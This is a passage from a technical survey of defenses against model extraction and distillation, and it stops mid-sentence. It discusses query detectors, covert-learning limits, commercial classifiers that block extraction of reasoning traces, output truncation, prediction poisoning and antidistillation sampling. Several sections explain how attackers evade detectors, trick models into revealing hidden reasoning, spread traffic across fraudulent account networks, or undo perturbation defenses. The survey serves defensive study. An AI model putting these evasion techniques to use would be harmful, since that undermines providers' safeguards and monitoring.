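VarDetect covers PRADA's main gap, but the test was fairly easy because general photographs look very different from house numbers or clothing. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images are much more alike. In these experiments, someone who sends similar kinds of images from unfamiliar classes counts as an honest customer. A Knockoff Nets attacker who queries a CIFAR-10 model with CIFAR-100 images closely fits that description, so VarDetect might miss the attack.

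An attacker with images from the victim's own domain is even harder to detect. VarDetect defines honest customers as those whose queries resemble the training data, and MixMatch attackers start with such images. If they send the images unaltered, there is no difference in distribution to measure, and any alarm that flagged them would also flag honest customers.

FDINet, the detector by Yao and colleagues, compares the victim model's internal features for each query with its features for a set of anchor images. For each class, the provider chooses as anchors the training images that the model classifies with the highest confidence. The distances form a list called the feature distortion index, which a second classifier uses to separate attacks from honest traffic. The method is based on the idea that attackers explore a wide range of inputs to learn as much as they can, so their queries tend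 to lie far from these typical examples.

FDINet needed only 50 queries to raise an alarm, with an average confidence of 96.08% on traffic signs. That figure is the detector's confidence, not the share of attacks it catches. It detected two data-free attacks, DFME and DaST, with 100% accuracy. Yao and colleagues also built an attack against their own detector, in which a publicly available network adjusts a query's features before the attacker sends it, and they report that FDINet can detect it. FDINet still depends on attackers' queries being unusual, so the MixMatch attacker remains a problem.

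### Covert learning: a limit on what detectors can do

Ran Canetti and Ari Karchmer showed in *Covert Learning* (2021) that for some models, an attacker can remove every difference between its queries and ordinary ones that a detector could find in a reasonable time. For other models, better detectors might still find subtler differences. Karchmer applied the 2021 result to model extraction in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023). Observational defenses look for attackers by analyzing the distribution of their queries.

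A provider could serve only accounts whose queries look like random draws. This defense seems promising for models that are hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn from chosen ones. The standard example is a decision tree, which reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. No known method learns decision trees efficiently from random examples, but efficient methods exist for an attacker who can choose the inputs. The defense would force attackers to send random queries, which wouldn't be enough to copy the model.

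Covert learning defeats this plan. The attacker uses a secret key to generate queries with a useful hidden structure, which look like random bits to anyone without the key. The attacker looks like an ordinary customer to the provider, but can use the key to interpret the answers and reconstruct the model.

The disguise depends on a problem called learning parity with noise, in which the goal is to find a secret set of positions in a string of bits. The solver gets many random strings, each labeled by whether the secret positions contain an odd or even number of ones. If every label is right, basic algebra quickly finds the positions. But if a small random share of the labels is wrong, nobody knows a fast method, and cryptographers commonly assume that there isn't one. A detector that could tell covert queries from random ones would disprove a version of this assumption.

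Karchmer's theorem shows that a detector can't reliably stop extraction if four conditions hold: the detector runs in a practical amount of time, honest clients can use the model freely, the model is equivalent to a decision tree of reasonable size, and learning parity with noise is very hard. Unlike an experiment, the theorem also covers detectors that nobody has invented yet.

The theorem applies much less broadly to real services. The main result assumes that honest queries are uniformly random strings of bits. Karchmer extends the attack to inputs whose features are independent but unevenly distributed, though only for models that depend on a few of those features. Photographs and sentences fit neither case, because neighboring pixels and neighboring words are strongly related. A covert attacker on an image service would need queries that pass for real photographs and also carry the hidden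 structure, and the theorem doesn't provide them. It also doesn't cover large neural networks in general. Defenses that change the answers, or make users do more computation to get them, remain possible.

Attackers may not need to disguise their queries to image classifiers, because random in-distribution images are enough to train a good copy, as Dziedzic and colleagues found with house numbers. Detection then fails because the queries look ordinary. The theorem matters most for models that reveal too little through ordinary queries to be copied that way.

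### Detection at a commercial provider

An attacker who wants a language model's reasoning trace often has to ask for it in the prompt. A provider can search prompts for such requests instead of measuring how a series of inputs is distributed.

*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, an October 12, 2026 post by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the post by Xu Chao (许超), describes one of these methods, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. The classifier has blocked requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within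 two hours of starting an attack.

The drop in harvested data is a more useful measure than a laboratory detection rate because it comes from real attackers. But it can't be credited to the classifier alone, since Anthropic, according to Xu, also restricted who can read or edit reasoning and tightened the usage limits of accounts that keep trying. The number of banned accounts doesn't show how many bans were correct, or how many of the attackers came back under other names.

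The more capable attackers expect bans and use many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes commercial proxy services that resell access to Claude through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customer requests. This made detection harder, because a monitor that examines one account at a time finds mostly ordinary traffic.

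A classifier that detects requests for a model's reasoning also misses some distillation. An attacker can send ordinary programming questions and train on the visible answers without ever asking for the reasoning, though these answers are poorer training material.

### False alarms and the score "accuracy preserved"

A false-positive rate of 0.1% sounds negligible. Whether it is depends on how rare extraction is. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are extraction attempts, and a classifier catches 90% of them. It flags 900 extraction requests. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 honest requests, or about 10,000. Only about 8% of the flags are right:

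$$\frac{900}{900 + 9{,}999} \approx 8.3\%$$

The result changes quickly as extraction becomes more common:

| Extraction attempts in 10 million requests | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,999 | 8.3% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,990 | 47.4% |
| 100,000 | 90,000 | 9,900 | 90.1% |

These volumes are invented, and extraction may make up a much larger share of Anthropic's real traffic than in the first row. Xu reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens (word fragments) of paid traffic from distillers. If such campaigns make up 1% of requests, nine in ten flags are correct. A smaller provider that few people want to copy could easily be in the first row with the same classifier.

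Every row has about 10,000 honest requests that are wrongly flagged. The table by Dziedzic and colleagues scores PRADA and VarDetect as "accuracy preserved", which holds only while the provider doesn't act on its alarms. If the provider blocks flagged requests, about 10,000 honest ones get no answer. Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for blocked requests, so honest customers would pay for requests that were never answered.

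The average loss of accuracy for honest users is small. If a blocked request counts as a wrong answer, a model with accuracy $a$ behind a classifier with false-positive rate $f$ has an accuracy of at least $a - f$ for these users. A model that is right 96.2% of the time would still score at least 96.1%. By that measure, a detector that blocks requests it flags belongs under "bounded", with a tighter bound than many active defenses could offer.

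The average doesn't show which customers bear the loss, especially when an alarm affects a whole account. PRADA at a threshold of 0.90 raised false alarms in 0.6% of chunks of 50 traffic-sign queries. If those alarms were independent, a customer sending 6,000 queries would have a 51% chance of at least one. They probably cluster, so most customers never see one and the self-driving cars see them regularly. Juuti and colleagues suggest that after an alarm the provider could block the client or return the second or third most likely class instead of the first. The second option would give a car wrongly identified as an attacker the wrong label for a stop sign.

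Pal and colleagues send their alarms to a security team, which can inspect the account before anyone acts. They don't raise an alarm for each odd query, because that would soon overwhelm the team. In the first row of the example, the team would have to check roughly 11 flags for every real attempt.

Pooling flags across requests helps a great deal. If a provider acts only when an account collects three flags in 100 requests, and errors are independent at a rate of 0.1%, about one honest account in 6,600 would reach three by chance. An account sending 100 extraction requests would collect about 90. The provider has to remember earlier flags, so the defense becomes stateful even if the classifier judges each request alone. But errors are rarely independent. A math teacher who keeps asking the model to spell out every step of its reasoning may be flagged for the same reason each time, and the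 provider would then mistake a repeated error for confirmation of extraction.

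## Giving less output: rounding, labels only and summarized reasoning

A provider that can't tell extraction from ordinary use can still give everyone less to copy. Truncation is the simplest way to change an answer, because the provider only has to leave part of it out. It doesn't require a detector or user records. How much honest customers lose depends on which part the provider removes.

### From probabilities to a single label

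The photograph with logits of 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox shows what each step takes away.

| What the service returns | Output for the photograph | Honest use that suffers |
|---|---|---|
| All probabilities | cat 0.66524, dog 0.24473, fox 0.09003 | None |
| Two decimals | cat 0.67, dog 0.24, fox 0.09 | Watching for rare classes, whose probabilities may round to zero |
| One decimal | cat 0.7, dog 0.2, fox 0.1 | Setting a precise cutoff for human review |
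| Top two classes | cat 0.67, dog 0.24 | Weighing the risk of less likely classes |
| Top label and its probability | cat 0.67 | Offering a second guess |
| Top label only | cat | Deciding which answers to trust |

Rounding to two decimals barely troubles an attacker. The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z_{\text{cat}} - z_{\text{dog}} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{cat}}}{p_{\text{dog}}}$$

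The true difference here is 1. An attacker who sees 0.67 and 0.24 calculates 1.03, and one who sees 0.7 and 0.2 calculates 1.25. Errors like these partly cancel out over thousands of queries. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding on softmax models in 2016 and found that rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect on their attack. Rounding to two or three places made the copies worse, but they were still far better than copies made from labels alone.

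The same rounding can matter a great deal to an honest customer. If a medical classifier gives a dangerous condition a probability of 0.004, a service that rounds to two decimal places returns zero, and the doctor never learns that the probability was higher than that.

Returning only the top two classes hides nothing in this example, because the probabilities add up to 1, so fox must have the remaining 9%. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, returning only the top two hides how the remaining probability is divided among the other 998.

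Returning only labels doesn't change a service's test accuracy, but a customer who sends every image below 60% confidence to a human reviewer can no longer do so. Shifting each probability by up to two percentage points would harm this customer much less, even though the probabilities would be slightly wrong.

### Attackers who need only labels

Most image classifiers are trained with one correct label per image and no probabilities for the other classes. An attacker with many good in-domain images can therefore train a good copy using only the victim model's labels, and with MixMatch needs labels for only some of the images.

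Probabilities help an attacker more when the images are a poor match for the victim model's task. Suppose an attacker sends a picture of a teapot to the animal classifier. The copy learns almost nothing from the label "cat", while probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% at least show how the victim model responds to shapes that weren't in its training data. Knockoff Nets uses all the scores, which probably explains much of its lead over CopyCat.

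Returning only labels is thus a reasonable defense against attackers with unsuitable data and a limited budget, but a weak one against a competitor in the same business, such as a rival medical company with its own unlabeled scans. That competitor may have the most to gain from copying the model.

### Token probabilities

A language model also computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary at each step. Some services used to return the few highest probabilities and let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that this combination revealed some of the model's parameters.

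The last layer of a language model multiplies an internal list of $d$ numbers, $h$, by a matrix $W$ to get a score for each token:

$$z = Wh$$

The vocabulary usually has tens of thousands of tokens, but $d$ is much smaller, so the scores can vary in only $d$ independent directions. With enough lists of scores, an attacker can count those directions to find $d$, and can recover $W$ up to a change of coordinates. Carlini and colleagues did this for less than 20 dollars with two older OpenAI models, and found that $d$ was 1,024 for Ada and 2,048 for Babbage. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered $d$ and estimated that recovering the whole matrix would cost less than 2,000 dollars.

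OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. Giving less output suited this problem well, because the attack depended on precise numbers that few customers needed. But the attack recovered only the last layer. Someone who wants to copy the model's abilities through distillation can train on its text without seeing any probabilities.

### Summaries in place of full reasoning

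Language model providers mostly limit output by hiding the reasoning trace, so users see the full answer but only a summary of the reasoning. Google's Gemini used to show users its reasoning but quickly stopped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* tentatively attributes this change to fear of distillation.

The protection summaries give depends partly on what the student could do before training. Suppose a student would solve 80% of a set of problems after training on full traces and 72% after training on summaries. Summaries would remove two-fifths of the gain from distillation if the student started at 60%, and four-fifths if it started at 70%.

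OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, compares summaries with full traces in a cybersecurity experiment. The teacher was an "Astra-class" model that worked on programming and defensive security tasks, according to a Japanese news report on the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). OpenAI trained two copies of the same student, one on the summaries that users see and the other on the full traces. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The largest reasoning budget in the table was about 520,000 tokens, and the small one was about 16,000.

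| Test | Stage and reasoning budget | Summaries | Full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning, largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning, largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After reinforcement learning, small | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning, largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After reinforcement learning, largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

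The student trained on full traces did better on both tests when it had a large reasoning budget. It did worse on ExploitBench when the budget was small, perhaps because it had learned a long-winded way of working that it couldn't finish within the smaller budget. OpenAI concluded that protecting exact traces limits the transfer of dangerous skills, and the results at the largest budget support that.

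On SEC-bench Pro, the apparent strength of the defense also depended on whether testing came before or after reinforcement learning. Before it, the student trained on summaries could do almost nothing, so hiding the reasoning looked like a nearly complete defense. Afterwards, that student reached four-fifths of the other student's score. On ExploitBench, however, the gap between the two students grew in percentage points.

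### Keeping the reasoning hidden

Summaries protect the full reasoning trace only if attackers can't get it some other way. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attackers who manipulated the company's models into revealing hidden reasoning without breaking its encryption. The campaign peaked at 16,000 requests over two days in July 2026.

OpenAI has since tested its defenses with six AI models in the role of attacker. These models saw only what an outside customer would see, and they changed their approach as the target responded. Their average success rates, as 日本時事新聞 reports them, fell steeply between two releases:

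| What the attacker wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning behind an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning behind the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% |

If each request in the July peak had been one such attack on an earlier question, about 8,600 traces would have leaked at the old rate and 32 at the new one. That is a large improvement, though real attackers may find methods that the six models didn't. Because the model and the defenses changed at the same time, the comparison also can't show how much of the improvement came from the defenses. The document doesn't include the share of honest requests that the defenses block by mistake, a figure Anthropic published for its own classifier.

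Several defenses contributed to the fall. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests for its reasoning while still answering ordinary requests for an explanation. One classifier examines inputs, and another checks outputs for leaked reasoning. The second also checks the values that the model passes to outside tools, because reasoning could leak there without appearing in the answer.

Another defense, the context check, ties reasoning to the conversation that produced it. Services often return hidden reasoning to the developer's program in encrypted form, so the program can send it back with the next message and the model can continue from where it stopped. GPT-6.2 accepts this reasoning only with the history it came from. If anyone has changed an earlier message, the service discards all the reasoning after it. OpenAI also prevents older, less protected models from reading the reasoning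 of newer ones.

Long conversations are expensive to send, so developers often have their programs replace old messages with a summary or shorten tool results. Some also change the model's settings partway through a conversation. With the context check, the model has to reason again after each of these changes, which uses more tokens, takes longer and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI recommends only adding to the conversation history, or shortening it with OpenAI's own tool, which keeps the later reasoning usable. Anthropic also had to ask some developers to change how their programs work.

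A context check can be stateless if each request includes the conversation and some proof of where the reasoning came from, because the service then doesn't need to look up what the customer did before. Its effect on accuracy is harder to classify because it depends on whether developers edit the history. Developers who never edit it get exactly the model's own answers, but those who do may get worse ones, with no limit on how much worse, so accuracy for them can't be classed as "preserved" or "bounded".

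Withholding a model's full reasoning also makes automated work harder to supervise. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to trace what a model did. He concedes that the reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong, and without it a bad process may run longer before anyone notices. A summary may include the warning, but the customer can't check what it left out. Tests of the final answers don't detect this harm.

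### Training that continues after distillation

The argument for summarizing reasoning is that a student trained on the summaries performs worse. Many tests of distillation defenses measure the student immediately after distillation, but a company that wants a competitive model would probably keep training it. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a realistic attacker would use reinforcement learning next.

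They first checked whether it would be worth the effort. The table shows the average accuracy of small student models, trained in different ways, on three sets of math problems.

| Student | Before training | Distillation only | Reinforcement learning only | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion parameters | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
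| Qwen, 3 billion | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama, 3 billion | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |

Every student model did best with both distillation and reinforcement learning. Adding distillation to reinforcement learning improved the Qwen models by around one percentage point or less, and Gemma and Llama by more than six points.

The two kinds of training improve different things. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and distillation supplies them. If a student solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

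$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A student model that succeeds on only 2% of attempts seems incapable in an ordinary test, but it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning can then make success more common, which it can't do for a student with no chance of succeeding. Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation was better at raising the share of problems a student could solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning was better at raising its accuracy on a single attempt.

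An approximate trace is therefore enough for a distiller if it lets the student occasionally solve problems it could never solve before.

To test whether summaries contain enough for this, Javaheri and colleagues used an open model as the teacher, so they had its full traces for comparison. They had one model summarize the traces, leaving out the full derivations, and a weak model write approximate reasoning from the summaries and answers. They then trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama student on either the original traces or the approximate ones. The approximate traces gave worse results after distillation alone. After reinforcement learning, the two students performed essentially the same on the two harder problem sets, and both did clearly better than a student trained without distillation.

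The result was similar for two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini, with the summaries their services actually return. The researchers also tried Gemini Flash 3.6 but had no full traces to compare. They informed all three companies before publishing.

These results call for some caution because the students were small and all the problems were mathematical. On the easiest set, grade-school word problems, training on approximate traces sometimes made a student forget more than training on full traces did. The main comparison leaves that set out because, the researchers argue, distillers go after problems the student can't yet solve. That is reasonable, but it means that "no gap" applies to hard math and not to everything the student knew.

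OpenAI's experiment also included reinforcement learning and still found an advantage for full traces. However, Javaheri and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens. On ExploitBench, full traces helped OpenAI's students at a budget of 520,000 tokens but not at 16,000. Both results fit the idea that summaries contain most of what a student needs for short problems, while full traces still help it learn to sustain very long work. OpenAI's round of reinforcement learning was also light, and its student learned from the summaries without a second model to expand them, so a more determined attacker might close more of the gap.

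Distillers seem to use reinforcement learning. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of having Claude grade answers against a rubric so that the grades could serve as rewards. Anthropic also described distillers generating tens of thousands of tasks for the same kind of training. Hiding a model's reasoning does little to prevent this, because a grade is useful without an explanation.

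A defense can thus look strong or weak depending on the attacker its designers had in mind. According to Javaheri and colleagues, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon and colleagues, 2026) had already made that general point but did not consider further training. When Javaheri and colleagues applied their test to antidistillation sampling, an active defense that alters the teacher's text, its low and medium settings also stopped working after reinforcement learning.

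A provider could respond by making summaries vaguer or cutting steps from the answers too. But a mathematician who asks for a proof needs the same steps as a distiller, and would probably move to a competitor that supplied them. Javaheri and colleagues think it makes more sense to withhold answers in a few dangerous fields, such as cybersecurity, where the loss to honest users may be worth it. They also think summaries still help in smaller ways, because they make distillers do extra processing and can keep passwords and other secrets that a model has memorized from leaking through its reasoning.

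Their findings also affect how to read Anthropic's reported 90% to 99% reduction in harvested data. The company was counting "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). A distiller who switched from full traces to summaries and final answers would reduce that count as much as one who stopped altogether.

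## Active defenses: altering outputs to spoil the copy's training

Truncation removes part of an answer and leaves the rest unaltered. A provider can instead return a complete answer with some of the numbers deliberately wrong. A customer who reads only the top label will hardly notice, but an attacker who trains on every number also learns the errors.

### Reverse sigmoid: distorting everything but the label

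Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, worked out an early version, which other researchers usually cite by its 2019 publication date. They first asked which false probabilities would do the most damage to a copy that already matched the victim model. The answer was to push the top class down and the unlikely classes up as far as possible. Customers would get nearly useless numbers that way, so Lee and colleagues settled on a smoother rule, the reverse sigmoid. It replaces each probability $p_j$ with

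$$\hat p_j = \alpha\left(p_j - \beta\left[s\big(\gamma\, s^{-1}(p_j)\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right]\right).$$

Here $s(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function and $s^{-1}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ is its inverse. The provider sets the strength $\beta$ and the shape $\gamma$, and $\alpha$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, a photograph with probabilities of 70% for cat, 20% for dog and 10% for fox comes back as 45%, 28% and 27%. A much clearer photograph, with 95%, 4% and 1%, comes back as 45%, 26% and 29%. Both are still labeled "cat", but they now look equally uncertain, and fox ranks above dog in the second.

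An attacker can't simply run the formula backwards, because probabilities of 5% and 19% both become about 0.36 before rescaling. If every class has two possible originals, an image's $K$ class probabilities could have come from up to $2^K$ combinations.

The formula doesn't always preserve the top label, though. At the same settings, if five classes have probabilities of 30%, 25%, 25%, 19% and 1%, the last class ends up with the highest number. Lee and colleagues require the defense to leave the label unchanged, but the smoother rule only approximates the solution that met this requirement. This may be why they describe the protected model's accuracy as "almost intact".

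Attackers can also ignore the probabilities and train only on the labels. Lee and colleagues accept this and say they aim to leave attackers with no better option. In their test on handwritten digits, a copy trained on true probabilities agreed with the victim on 97% of images after 300 samples. A copy trained on labels needed 64 times as many samples, 19,200, to reach 96%. They also tested attackers who built the same distortion into the copy, tried to reverse it, or trained with a different loss, and none did better than the labels-only attacker.

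The reverse sigmoid therefore protects a model at most about as well as returning only labels does. It still gives customers rough probabilities, but like truncation it does little against a competitor with plenty of suitable images.

### Prediction poisoning: turning the gradient

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, chose the false numbers by what they would do to the copy's training. A network learns in small steps. For each image, the training program works out which change to the copy's weights $w$ would bring its probabilities $F(x;w)$ closer to the answer it was given. If that answer is the true vector $y$, and the copy trains with the usual cross-entropy loss, the direction of the step is

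$$u = \sum_k y_k\, \nabla_w \log F_k(x;w) = G^\top y.$$

Row $k$ of the matrix $G$ is the direction that raises the copy's log-probability for class $k$ fastest, so the step is a blend of these directions, weighted by the answer. If the provider returns an altered vector $\tilde y$, the step becomes $G^\top \tilde y$. The provider looks for the vector that turns this step furthest from the true one:

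$$\max_{\tilde y}\ \left\lVert \frac{G^\top \tilde y}{\lVert G^\top \tilde y\rVert} - \frac{G^\top y}{\lVert G^\top y\rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

Dividing by the lengths leaves only the directions. The expression equals $2(1-\cos\theta)$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two steps, so it runs from 0 when they agree to 4 when they are opposite. The choice is subject to two constraints:

$$\tilde y_k \ge 0,\ \ \sum_k \tilde y_k = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_k |\tilde y_k - y_k| \le \varepsilon.$$

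The first condition keeps $\tilde y$ a valid set of probabilities. The second limits the total change to any one answer to a budget $\varepsilon$. A variant called MAD-argmax also requires $\tilde y$ to have the same top class as $y$.

The provider can't compute $G$, because it depends on a copy that only the attacker has. Orekondy and colleagues used a stand-in network instead, and found that an untrained one with random weights worked best. They suspect this is because a network with a high loss gives clearer gradients. To find $\tilde y$, they test moving all the probability to each class, pick the class that would change the step's direction most, and then move only as far toward it as the budget allows.

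They describe the extra computation as minimal, but Dziedzic and colleagues call it substantial. The matrix has one gradient for every class, so a classifier of 200 bird species needs 200 gradients per query.

### What the budget guarantees

Suppose a photograph's true probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for cat, dog and fox. A budget of 0.4 allows the provider to return (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), because cat loses 0.2 and fox gains 0.2. The label is still "cat". A budget of 0.8 allows (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), which changes the label to "fox".

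The effect on an untrained copy that gives each of three classes a probability of one third is easy to work out if we consider only its raw scores. Each training step changes these scores by the difference between the answer and the copy's current probabilities.

| Answer returned | Push on cat, dog and fox | Angle from the true push |
|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | +0.37, −0.13, −0.23 | 0° |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | +0.17, −0.13, −0.03 | 28° |
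| (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | −0.03, −0.13, +0.17 | 110° |

The smaller change only slows the copy in learning to label this input a cat, while the larger one trains it to label the input a fox.

To make "dog" as probable as "cat", the provider must move half the gap between their probabilities from cat to dog. The loss and the gain both count toward the total change, so it equals the gap. A label is therefore safe whenever its lead over the second class is larger than the budget. Our photograph has a lead of 0.5, so a budget of 0.4 can't change its label. A photograph with 45% for cat and 40% for dog has a lead of only 0.05, so the same budget could easily change its label to dog.

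The bound guarantees an honest customer two things. First, no single probability is off by more than half the budget, so at a budget of 0.4, a reported 50% means somewhere between 30% and 70%. Second, the label is the model's own whenever the model was confident enough. The budget doesn't limit how many labels change, because that depends on how many images customers send for which the model has low confidence. Customers are also most likely to need the model's prediction for these images.

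### How much protection it bought

Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against four attacks, each with 50,000 queries. The defense lowered the victim's test accuracy by 1% to 2% and the copies' accuracy by 30% to 53% for handwritten digits and 13% to 28% for birds. They also report that attackers needed 10 to 100 times as many queries to copy a defended model as accurately as an undefended one.

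Their most striking figure is an 85-fold increase in the attacker's error rate. Because an error rate can't exceed 100%, this is possible only for a copy that started below about 1.2%. Only one of the 24 undefended copies in their experiments was that accurate, a copy of the digit classifier made with Knockoff Nets. The error rates of the other copies could only have risen by a much smaller factor.

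How much accuracy honest users lose depends on how strongly the defense alters the outputs. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021), which presents an attack that needs only labels, tested prediction poisoning on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier's accuracy stayed at 91.56% at a weak setting and fell to 89.45% at a stronger one.

When Orekondy and colleagues truncated outputs to the top-1 label instead of poisoning them, the Knockoff Nets copy of their CIFAR-10 classifier lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, so poisoning had a clear advantage there. The copy of their bird classifier lost 23.4 points, which is in the same range as poisoning achieved, and truncation gave no customer a wrong label. But truncation removes more information than poisoning does, changing the output vector by about 1 on average, out of a possible 2.

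MAD-argmax never changes the label, so an attacker can always discard the probabilities and do as well as someone attacking a labels-only service. Prediction poisoning can beat truncation against such an attacker only by changing some labels, which means some honest customers get wrong ones. This fits the weak results that Oliynyk and colleagues later got from defenses that changed very few labels.

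### Attacks that undo the changes

An attacker who knows how the defense works may be able to recover the original numbers. Suppose Orekondy's program favors the fox class, with a budget of 0.4. It raises fox's probability by exactly 0.2, half the budget, and shrinks the other two in proportion, which turns (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) into about (0.54, 0.16, 0.30).

The attacker doesn't know which class the program favored but can test each one by subtracting 0.2 from it and scaling up the rest. Testing fox gives (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and testing cat gives (0.34, 0.22, 0.43). Dog is impossible because its probability would be negative. Trained classifiers are usually confident, so fox is the better guess. More classes don't make this much harder, since at most five can have 20% or more in any one answer.

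*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes the general weakness of fixed distortions. If the same input always gets the same altered output, an attacker can collect examples and learn to reverse the change. D-DAE, an attack published in 2023, does this without a formula for the particular defense. It infers the kind of defense from the victim model's outputs, then uses a generative network to turn altered output vectors back into clean ones. To train that network, the attacker can apply known defenses to their own model and keep the clean and altered versions of each output.

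ModelGuard, a defense published in 2024, assumes that attackers will try to recover the original output vector from the altered one. They can at best estimate it from all the vectors that could have led to the altered one. ModelGuard therefore tries to release a vector that carries as little information about the original as possible, within a limit on distortion.

A defense can prevent recovery of the original output by returning the same answer for several originals. With a budget of 0.2, the vectors (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) can both become (0.65, 0.15, 0.2), and no recovery network can identify the original from that answer. This is similar to carefully planned rounding. Customers also lose the distinction between the two vectors, and the labels-only attack still works if the defense leaves the label unchanged.

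### Antidistillation sampling

Someone distilling a language model usually sees only text, so the provider has no probability vector to distort but can still influence which words the model writes. In antidistillation sampling, Savani and colleagues change how the teacher chooses each token so that a student trained on the text gets worse at a chosen task.

The provider again needs a stand-in for a model it can't see, here called the proxy student, with weights $\theta$. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be its loss on the task, for example on a set of worked math problems. If the proxy trained for one small step of size $\eta$ on a candidate token $t$, after the text $c$ written so far, its loss would change by

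$$\Delta(t) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta \nabla \log p(t \mid c;\theta)\big) - \ell(\theta) \approx \eta\,\big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta),\, \nabla \log p(t \mid c;\theta)\big\rangle.$$

A positive value means learning this token would do harm. Computing the value directly would take a separate gradient for every vocabulary token at every step of the answer.

Savani and colleagues avoid this because the product of the two gradients can be read the other way round. It is also the rate at which the token's log-probability changes when the proxy's weights move in the direction $g = \nabla \ell(\theta)$, which makes the proxy worse at the task. The provider can calculate $g$ once and keep two slightly shifted versions of the proxy:

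$$\hat\Delta(t) = \frac{\log p(t \mid c;\theta + \delta g) - \log p(t \mid c;\theta - \delta g)}{2\delta}$$

One version is a little worse at math and the other a little better. Tokens that the worse version prefers get a positive score. The teacher then picks its next token with probability

$$P(t \mid c) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\log p_T(t \mid c)}{\tau} + \lambda \hat\Delta(t)\right),$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's own distribution, $\tau$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defense. Suppose the teacher at a temperature of 1 would choose between two words with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the second term favors the less likely word by 0.4, the choice becomes almost exactly even.

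In the main experiments, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the proxy a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the real student a Llama model of about the same size as the proxy. The defense worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects, the teacher scored 72% and the student 52% without the defense. When the defense lowered the teacher's score by four points, the student's fell to as low as 40%. Raising the teacher's temperature, which makes its outputs more random, also lowered its score by four points but left the student at 52%.

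The tradeoff looked even better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. When the teacher's accuracy fell from 90% to 89%, the student's fell from 65% to 56%. To make the student less accurate than it was before distillation, the provider had to accept a teacher accuracy of about 70%. Raising the temperature would have had the same effect only after reducing the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

The defense is stateless because each token depends only on the current conversation. Its limit on accuracy loss is weaker than that of prediction poisoning. The provider can tune $\lambda$ to keep the average drop in a benchmark score acceptable, but nothing limits the change to a particular answer. One badly chosen word early in a calculation can make the rest of it wrong.

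### Attackers who pick the useful traces

Savani and colleagues tested a student that trained on every trace equally. Allouah and colleagues gave the attacker one more ability, to decide how much weight each trace should get. For each trace $y$ answering a question $x$, the attacker calculates a value $v$ that measures how far training on it would improve the student on some problems held back for this purpose. Within each small batch $B$ of traces, the weights are

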